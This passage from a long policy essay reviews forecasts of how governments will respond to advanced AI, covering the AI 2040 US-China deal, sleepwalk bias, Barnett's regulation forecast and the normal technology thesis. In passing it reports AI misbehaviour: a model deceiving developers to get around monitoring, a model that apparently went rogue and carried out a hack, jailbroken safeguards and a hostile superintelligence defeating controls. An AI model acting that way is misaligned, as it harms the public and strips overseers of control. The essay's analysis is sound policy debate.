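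It is hard to forecast from either precedent. Aschenbrenner picked two emergencies in which the government eventually acted on a huge scale, but estimating how often that happens also requires counting the emergencies in which it did little. The danger was also easy to see by the time Washington acted. Much of the world was at war in December 1941, and people were dying in American hospitals in March 2020. An AI that became dangerous inside a company's data center might be much less visible to the public.

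### What has happened since 2024

Some of what Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls for the government to get more involved in securing AI research.

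AI spending has also reached the level of earlier national projects, though the money is largely private. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. That is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data center venture led by OpenAI and its partners.

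The takeover itself has not happened. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasted the lack of state involvement in AI with the government's role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. In 2026 federal agencies put heavy pressure on individual companies, including Anthropic, but by early December the leading companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for them.

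One of the triggers Aschenbrenner expected has had little effect so far. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. He expected such a discovery to give every senator a strong opinion. But an allegation in a report is less shocking than the arrest of a spy, and his forecast has until 2028 to come true.

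An early critic, Kannegieter (2024), attacked his view of AI instead. *AI Timelines and National Security* argued that language models can't reason, that developers may run out of good training data, and that nobody knows how to stop models from making things up. These objections were about the speed of AI progress, and several are now out of date. For example, Kannegieter doubted that models could do AI research, a doubt that is hard to maintain after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

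His point about governments has held up better. He warned that leaders who believe they have only three years to win an existential race could justify almost anything, including nationalizing AI companies. As evidence he cited the red scares and the domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbors, which helped lead America into the Vietnam War. These cases support Aschenbrenner's claim that a frightened American government can act on a huge scale, but they also suggest that it can do so on the basis of a mistaken theory.

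### What AI 2040 asks of governments

*AI 2040* begins on a path similar to *AI 2027*'s, though superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Several alarms like the one over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that worried the White House in 2026, convince the US government that it can't control events while racing China. AI dominates the 2028 election, and in 2029 the President proposes a joint regime to Beijing. AI Futures Project calls this Plan A. The alternatives include Plan D, which is roughly the race ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan S, a complete shutdown.

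Since the two governments don't trust each other, the deal has to be worth signing even for a country that expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains much of the procedure in Astral Codex Ten. The governments have to do six things:

1. **Control new chips.** Only a few companies, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, can design or make advanced AI chips. Both governments order them to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check.
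2. **Find the existing chips.** Most are in data centers too big to hide, and sales records help to trace the others. AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5% of them.
3. **Move the chips to sites that the other side can inspect.** Monitoring equipment there shows inspectors what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get this technology ready.
4. **Make AI research public.** Companies have to reveal how they train their models, so regulators abroad can check the work and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders.
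5. **Agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together.** In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
6. **Leave their data centers open to attack.** Each country can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own. To make this easier, China puts data centers in Canada and the United States puts some in Mongolia.

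Other countries join in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. In 2040 humans hand some of the most dangerous decisions, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AIs they have come to trust, and the development of superintelligence begins.

The plan considers the possibility that China cheats by hiding the undiscovered 1.5% of chips. AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. It puts the chance of success at less than 10% and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worth making. One reader disagreed, arguing that China could gain from the deal by slowing America down, even if its secret project failed.

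### What counts as a prediction

The AI Futures Project says that Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction." It recommends that governments carry out the plan and predicts what would happen if they did. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening. So a critic who says that the US government probably won't carry it out agrees with them.

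This defense is fair, but it covers only America's choices. Alexander says that America makes good choices by stipulation, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that is in its interest. China's consent is therefore a prediction, and AI Futures Project has to show that Beijing would want to sign.

The years after 2029 are harder to classify. The governments ban dangerous research, monitor robots and pause at the right moment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, asks whether these wise decisions are a forecast or a hope. According to Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, who advised on the scenario, also found it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. AI Futures Project published a supplement on its assumptions partly to clear this up, and says it wishes it had separated the two better.

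### Whether both countries would sign

The AI Futures Project expects China to agree mainly because China is losing. The United States has better models and more computing power in 2029, and an enforced tie would be better for China than defeat. China also shares some American fears, such as social disruption and loss of control.

The review doubts that China's leaders would see it that way. It puts the American lead at about eight months. It questions whether that lead will grow, whether it would be decisive, and whether China's leaders would notice in time. China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, so they may not feel they need one of the most invasive agreements in history. A member of AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

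That reply is sound, but both governments still have to want the same deal at the same time, and Friedman explains why this is hard. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Even if China's leaders understood the risks, they might prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

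Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but answers that peace treaties and other agreements often include concessions that seemed impossible until the day of signing. Some do, though other negotiations have failed because the concessions really were impossible. His better argument is that with AI this powerful, both sides would gain a great deal from an agreement, which makes one more likely. How much they would gain depends partly on whether the scenario's forecast for AI is right.

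### Whether Washington could carry it out

Friedman's other main objection applies even if AI moves as fast as the scenario says. He points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centers, that Congress controls spending, that courts decide property claims, and that the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Winning an election on AI doesn't give a President the staff or the legal authority to reorganize the industry.

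He also rejects the idea that fear makes governments more capable in general. China is good at directing companies and building things quickly but bad at letting outsiders audit them. America has strong courts and private experts but much less practice commanding industry. In his view, Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. The CARES Act and the faulty tests support him, since the same government was fast at one task and slow at another within the same two months.

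The most concrete problem is verification. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify rules for data centers within a few years with serious effort. According to Friedman, AI Futures Project itself judges that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Yet its scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. If governments do little now, they will have fewer options in 2029, however determined they are by then.

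They may also have less time than the scenario gives them. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is before the President in *AI 2040* makes his proposal.

AI Futures Project partly answers the question of legal authority in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which argues that the President already has great power over AI companies because he can invoke the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model's release. One commenter replied that a President who uses these powers loses political support and might lose in court. Krier, who works at an AI company and once worked for the British government, had worried instead that the plan would work too well as a tool of the state, since a government that could monitor most AI use might spy on its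 citizens. AI Futures Project says that public research and more AI companies would make such abuse harder than it is today.

Krier's objections also depend partly on his view of AI. He doubts the plan's forecast of explosive growth and doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. AI Futures Project replies that it doesn't expect a sudden leap either, but a smooth acceleration over months or years. A member of its team thinks most of the disagreement depends on whether Krier believes in superintelligence at all. But another commenter, who firmly expected superintelligence, was also skeptical of the plan. Friedman's points about Congress and the courts don't depend on slow AI progress either. They would be harder to answer in a fast takeoff, because a President would have less time to overcome each obstacle.

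### Whether the deal would last

AI Futures Project estimates that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander uses past arms control agreements as precedents. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. These examples suggest that rivals can sometimes cooperate for as long as Plan A needs, though counting on it would be unwise.

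Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that if the deal collapsed, the world would be worse off than before it. The deal holds back software while companies keep adding computing power, which grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year might then take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040, too fast for any government to respond.

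AI 2040's main safeguard is the threat to destroy the data centers. Carrying out that threat if the deal broke down would eliminate much of the extra computing power. But a leader would have to be willing to wreck a growing part of their own economy, perhaps within hours.

According to the review, probably no one would know when to trigger the destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can see it. The warning of a dangerous AI would be more like a divided panel of experts deciding that something had probably gone wrong. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. Friedman adds that data centers are vulnerable, unlike nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, and this could tempt either side to strike first.

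The governments have few ways to settle disputes short of destroying each other's computers. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, which American regulators want to ban. The President calls Xi Jinping, they yell at each other and bargain, and Xi gives in. The review objects that countries sign agreements to have something better than this. A member of AI Futures Project replied that even a deal with so little structure would improve on the present, and invited critics to suggest better institutions. The deal may be an improvement once it exists, but a government asked to make its economy vulnerable to a rival would probably want to know the rules before agreeing.

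### Scenario scrutiny and the decision to act

AI Futures Project tests policy proposals through scenario scrutiny, which requires the proposer to write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposal succeeds, repeatedly asking what happens next. One of its examples is legal liability for AI companies. A law that makes companies pay for damage might have prevented some risky releases in *AI 2027*, but it does nothing about OpenBrain's choice between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to China. Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good.

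AI Futures Project has put much of Plan A through this test. It asked how China might cheat and estimated how likely the deal is to fail. It also wrote in repeated alarms and an election about AI, which give the government reasons to act. But the scenario stipulates that a wise President chooses Plan A at the decisive moment, so nobody has tested that choice in the same way.

A recommendation assumes that someone can choose to follow it, so it is reasonable to stipulate the President's decision, but less so to stipulate everyone else's. AI Futures Project's question about equilibrium also applies to members of Congress, judges and executives, some of whom would lose money or power under Plan A. A fuller test would start with a President who wants the deal and let the others resist it.

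It would also let the President consider other options. A reader of AI Futures Project's launch post asked why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies. Candidates in the scenario try out increasingly dramatic ideas during the campaign, and the reader expects the simplest to win. The Defense Production Act offers some authority for a takeover, and the US has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. Aschenbrenner assumes much the same alarm in Washington but predicts that it leads to a national project to beat China. AI Futures Project explains why it prefers a deal, but that isn't evidence that frightened politicians would prefer one too.

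Another reader doubted that incentives are a good guide to American policy. He cited President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and thought that a personal insult from Xi could change US policy even if the national interest stayed the same. If he is right, Presidents might sign or leave the deal on impulse. A President who took office in 2029 could serve only until January 2037, so at least one successor would have to keep the deal for it to last until 2040.

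## The claim that forecasters assume governments will sleepwalk

Critics can dispute individual government decisions in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, but a 2016 argument by the philosopher Stefan Schubert gives a more general reason for doubt. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution.

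### Two causes and five conditions

Schubert thinks sleepwalk bias has two main causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings, which sound too pessimistic when someone reads them as predictions.

He adds that predictions may work better than warnings. Everyone knows that somebody will do something about a coming disaster, so a warning about what happens if nobody acts is easy to dismiss. Saying that the disaster will happen is more alarming, so people who want to prevent it have a reason to predict it, even though success would prove them wrong.

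The first cause doesn't fit *AI 2027* very well, since its US government constantly reacts to events, though mostly to China. The second cause fits better, because Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped to change what happens.

Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but argues that they do so less often than forecasters expect. He also allows that people who study existential risk may have overcome this bias, or even overcorrected for it.

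After readers offered counterexamples, he listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. **Speed:** the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. **Visibility:** it is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it.
3. **Salience:** people can see the danger, but it doesn't worry them (especially voters) enough to override more immediate concerns.
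4. **Conflict:** the parties are at odds, or each hopes that others will bear the cost.
5. **Difficulty:** the problem is technically harder than people first thought.

### Y2K, 1914 and 2008

Y2K, one of Schubert's examples, meets none of these conditions. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Everyone knew the deadline, and engineers could demonstrate the fault by setting a test machine's clock forward. Each organization benefited from fixing its own systems, and the repairs were tedious but well understood. Americans spent roughly $100 billion on the problem, and little went wrong on January 1.

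But countries that had done much less to prepare for Y2K, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Y2K is good evidence that people respond to a visible deadline, but weaker evidence that their response averted a catastrophe, since the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

One reader raised the First World War as a counterexample. The crisis lasted more than five weeks, from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on June 28, 1914 to Britain's entry into the war on August 4. Diplomats had time to exchange proposals, and the danger of a general war was obvious to them. Schubert classifies this case as conflict. Speed also mattered near the end, because each general staff feared that its enemies would mobilize first.

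The governments of 1914 issued ultimatums and called up millions of men, and each could justify its decisions as necessary for its security. A government can therefore be busy and still sleepwalk, which is roughly what the US government does in *AI 2027*.

The 2008 financial crisis is Schubert's example of poor visibility. Banks had spread the risk of bad mortgages through securities that few people understood, and regulators underestimated the danger. It became obvious when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue 18 days later, after the House had voted down an earlier version, but by then it was too late to prevent a deep recession.

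All three cases fit Schubert's conditions, but he drew up those conditions with two of the cases in mind, so this is a weak test. A better test would be to collect many predictions of disaster before anyone knew the results, then check whether disasters that forecasters gave a 50% chance happened less than half the time. One reader suggested gathering a representative sample but noted how hard that would be, and nobody seems to have done it.

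Scoring the sample would also be difficult. Schubert's readers disagreed about whether Malthus had predicted mass hunger or only described what would happen if the population grew without limit, and about whether climate change counts as a disaster that has already happened. Without such a sample, anyone can find examples for either side, and sleepwalk bias remains a plausible hypothesis about forecasters.

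### Which conditions depend on the speed of AI

Schubert mentions AGI as a possible case of poor visibility, but a takeoff could meet all five conditions. A slower takeoff would clearly remove only the first condition.

| Condition | How it could arise in a takeoff | Would a slower takeoff help? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months | Yes, directly |
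| Visibility | Companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them | Somewhat, but disclosure matters more |
| Salience | Voters care more about prices or jobs | Somewhat, since there is more time for alarming incidents |
| Conflict | Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down alone | Not by itself |
| Difficulty | Aligning superintelligence is harder than companies expect | Only by giving researchers more time |

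The Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027* shows why conflict matters so much. Slower progress would give the committee more time to think, but the committee would still face a rival two months behind.

Faster AI progress can make the conflict worse, though. By then, OpenBrain makes more algorithmic progress in two months than ordinary research would make in eight years. If AI were advancing slowly, a two-month lead would matter much less and be easier to give up.

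### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied Schubert's idea to AI in November 2023. He complained that many stories about AI risk assumed people would not pay attention. In one story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people would be far more frightened than by an oil spill, which they understand, because this harm would come from a new technology that was growing more powerful every year.

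Barnett thought events were proving Schubert right. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain had called an international summit. Leading scientists had warned that AI might cause human extinction, and Congress was holding hearings. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy, so Barnett expected governments to do much more as it became powerful.

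He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation or have a separate AI check whether it was lying. He put the chance at 75–94% if AI transformed the world before 2035.

Barnett's argument depends partly on his expectation that AI capabilities would grow noticeably over years, which would let people study each new danger as it appeared. He contrasted this with an older scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in which a small team builds a self-improving AI in a basement and the intelligence explosion takes weeks or hours. In that scenario, governments would have no reason to regulate the project until it was too late. Barnett was right that AI has developed much more publicly than that.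 But a takeoff could still be fast after years of visible progress, and one commenter pointed out that regulation might then fail to keep up.

Other readers argued that the policies Barnett cited hadn't come about by default, because people worried about AI had worked hard for them. The Washington Times (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that when Trump revoked Biden's order, a former defense intelligence official celebrated the end of a measure that "AI doomers" had worked hard to put in place. But China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and the European Union drafted its AI Act before fears of extinction became widespread. Governments evidently regulate AI without much prompting from such advocates, though often because of dangers other than extinction.

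Barnett answered that he was predicting what would happen in the real world, where advocates were certain to keep working. That is a sensible way to forecast, but it doesn't support his further claim that some of these problems would probably be solved without more effort from advocates.

Some readers thought the new rules were too weak to count as evidence. One said that almost nothing less than a complete halt would reassure him, because nobody understood how the models worked. Barnett was arguing about the direction of policy, and he agreed that existing rules might not be enough. Another reader warned that the trend could reverse.

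### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). Under Biden, leading companies had to share safety test results for powerful models with the government. The revocation immediately stopped work on key safety and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy to maintain American leadership in AI. In May the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban.

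Some states then did what Barnett expected the country to do. California adopted SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and New York followed in December, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes. The California law's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except during tests designed to provoke deception, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

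This is only part of what Barnett predicted, since having to report deception is different from having to look for it. A company that never checked its models carefully might have nothing to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

The federal government became more active again in 2026. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary system for assessing advanced models but ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department required export licenses that month for two Anthropic models after researchers found ways around their safeguards.

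Congress faced something closer to Hobbhahn's story that summer, when an OpenAI model went rogue and carried out a hack. A House bill in July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A month later, one congressman was still trying to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the hack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

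Schubert was right that politicians wouldn't forget such an incident within days, but they were slow to pass legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September 17, eight weeks after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Congress took no longer than that to pass the CARES Act during Covid. The comparison is a little unfair, since the hack did far less damage than the virus and Congress is usually away in August. But it suggests that after an alarming incident, politicians may propose laws long before they pass any.

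Pressure for a law continued to build. Members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave the country with fewer rules than before.

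Barnett's prediction has until 2035 to come true. Early in 2026 a prediction market still gave an 82% chance to a question that appears to be his, according to Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. He also expected rules to grow stricter as AI improved, but federal rules became looser in 2025 while models were improving quickly, because voters had elected a President with different priorities. In a takeoff lasting a year, such a reversal could matter more than the long-term trend.

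### Whether a stronger response would be enough

Rob Bensinger of MIRI thinks the case for expecting doom depends very little on whether governments sleepwalk. Schubert had noticed that only one of Bensinger's ten main reasons for expecting AI to end in ruin concerned society's response. Schubert thought the list worked better as a warning than as a prediction. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, suspected that MIRI's argument was more about sociology than computer science.

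Bensinger answered both in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He said he needed only weak assumptions about people, such as that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AI, at least one would, and that humanity doesn't reliably increase its efforts to match the importance and difficulty of a problem. He was quite unsure whether people would panic and ban things. A panic might delay superintelligence by 5 years, or even 20, but if it came in 2055 instead of 2035 he would still expect a catastrophe, because someone would still have to align it and prevent others from misusing it.

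Schubert argued that if doom depends on society's response, and nobody knows what that response will be, nobody should be very confident of doom. Bensinger agreed, and called this uncertainty one of his largest reasons for hope. But he thought survival required so much of society that he could expect failure without knowing how it would happen. Similarly, someone could doubt that a beginner will reach the top of Everest without predicting where the climb will end.

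This reply is sound if alignment is as hard as Bensinger believes, but we can't learn whether it is from the history of governments. If alignment is only moderately hard, a government could make an enormous difference by providing 20 extra years for research.

Bensinger's defense doesn't work for *AI 2027*, because humanity's survival in its scenario depends on one narrow vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore need to be roughly right about how governments behave.

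Bensinger also argued that a sane world would start work on a problem like this too early, to leave itself plenty of time. Y2K suggests that a late start can still work. Programmers had warned about two-digit years since the 1970s, but organizations did most of the repairs in the late 1990s, though they knew how to fix the problem and exactly how long they had.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, answer the question *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that it depends on how and how soon governments act. They often meet policymakers who think the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will solve the problem, so each group can leave the work to the other.

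Their most striking example is the chief executive of Google, who called the underlying risk of human extinction "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. His argument is close to Schubert's, but he could reduce the danger himself. Schubert had warned that optimistic predictions might be self-defeating, which is most likely when the people making them are the ones who need to act.

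The supplement says that governments had produced nothing close to a serious response by August 2025. It cites an adviser who found that most of Congress didn't seem to believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. The bills of 2026 suggest that legislators have since become more worried, though a bill on audits doesn't show that its sponsors expect superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also fear that officials will misunderstand the problem and treat AI as a normal technology that they mustn't overregulate. Those officials could know everything the companies know about their models and still do little, because they wouldn't believe that a catastrophe was coming.

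## The normal technology view: governments have time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think officials should treat AI as a normal technology, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear they will do. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. If they are right, governments have much more time than takeoff scenarios give them.

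### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organizations and laws adapt. In an example from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, the method is the large language model and the product is an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage might bring "extreme personalization."

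Each stage takes time, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't cause an equally sudden change in the economy. "AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Finding out what worked took a lot of experimenting.

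Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap in the use of AI. By August 2024, less than two years after generative AI reached the mass market, 40% of American adults used it. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but buying one cost far more than trying a chatbot does. And people used AI for only 0.5–3.5% of their working hours.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds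 of cases in hospitals.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that these examples come from unusually cautious institutions, and that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but many won't use it. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a survey they cite, most doctors used AI, but for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year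 before.

Part of the disagreement comes from the surveys counting different things. Professionals seem to have adopted AI quickly as an assistant but have been much slower to let it make decisions. The evidence for slow diffusion is therefore good where AI would replace human judgment, but weaker where one person can open a chatbot.

### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes more from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, than from intelligence. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but believe people can prevent it from gaining too much power. They also doubt that AI alone will be much more capable than people who use AI.

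"AI as Normal Technology" favors controls that don't require a person to approve every action. A company can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. It can also limit the system to the data and tools its task requires, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. The paper opposes relying only on training AI to behave well. It also opposes requiring human approval for every action, because that would either waste the benefits of automation or lead people to approve actions without checking them. Companies have a commercial reason to control AI well, since badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. They will also want to see a system succeed at minor tasks before trusting it with major ones.

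This case is stronger if AI can't manipulate the people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such tests show little about dangerous requests, since people often give to charity willingly, but the result still makes their prediction less likely to be right. The race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion anyway.

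AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls can work while AI is close to human level. But it says using them against a hostile superintelligence would be like using ordinary website encryption to defend yourself against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how capable AI becomes.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come through its use, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which try to limit who can get powerful AI. These policies include requiring licenses to build models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

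"AI as Normal Technology" raises several objections to nonproliferation. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. A society that relied on keeping models secret would be very vulnerable if one leaked. Restricting AI to a few companies would give those companies more power and leave many products dependent on the same model, with the same flaws. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

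Resilience puts the defenses closer to the possible harm. For bioweapons, this could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For hacking, it means fixing flaws before attackers exploit them, as Buterin also proposed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, uses software that finds security flaws automatically as its main precedent. Such programs have been better than humans at finding flaws for years and are free to download, yet they became core tools for defenders, who know their own systems best. The transition to the internet was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

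The precedent shows that spreading a dangerous tool can help defenders, at least when they can repair their systems quickly. It is less reassuring about biology, because defenders can't patch the human immune system as they can software. AI Futures Project also questions whether spreading technology helps a government respond to surprises. After a terrorist attack, for example, officials could tighten financial sanctions more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Giving AI to more defenders also won't help if their AI is misaligned too.

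Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting open models would make the world more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Much of the rest of their program, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whichever view is right.

### What the thesis implies about governments

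Narayanan and Kapoor don't criticize the governments in *AI 2027*, either in their original essay or in the guide, where they compare the two views. They also don't offer a scenario of their own. They think this kind of forecasting makes sense only to people who already share the *AI 2027* worldview. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will be like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. Any criticism or defense of scenario governments must therefore be inferred from their thesis.

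If AI takes as long to transform the economy as electricity did, Congress has 40 years to respond, whereas most of the takeoff in *AI 2027* fits into one year. Someone who accepted the normal technology thesis could then object that takeoff scenarios make governments too passive, because regulators would have many chances to notice and correct problems.

Regulators have sometimes acted quickly. Automated trading may have contributed to a brief stock market crash on May 6, 2010, and five weeks later regulators approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too fast. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In both cases, regulators already had authority over the industry.

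Regulation of new industries has often taken much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. Regular steamboat service began in America in 1807, but Congress didn't pass an effective safety law until 1852. Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulators have been slow to act on social media. So governments might not use the time that slow diffusion gives them to adapt.

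The thesis also implies that governments don't need emergency powers. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it does more of the following:

- restricts an activity because of harms that people only anticipate
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking through unilateral measures such as emergency declarations

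They don't apply this test to *AI 2027*, but its slowdown ending meets all three criteria. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five companies' AI projects because of a danger that hasn't yet materialized.

They give encryption as an example of how such measures can go wrong. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is evidence that governments can overreact to a new technology. But the restrictions look foolish now because encryption turned out to do far more good than harm, and the two sides disagree about whether the same will be true of powerful AI.

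Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the thesis still leaves room for some regulation, including laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

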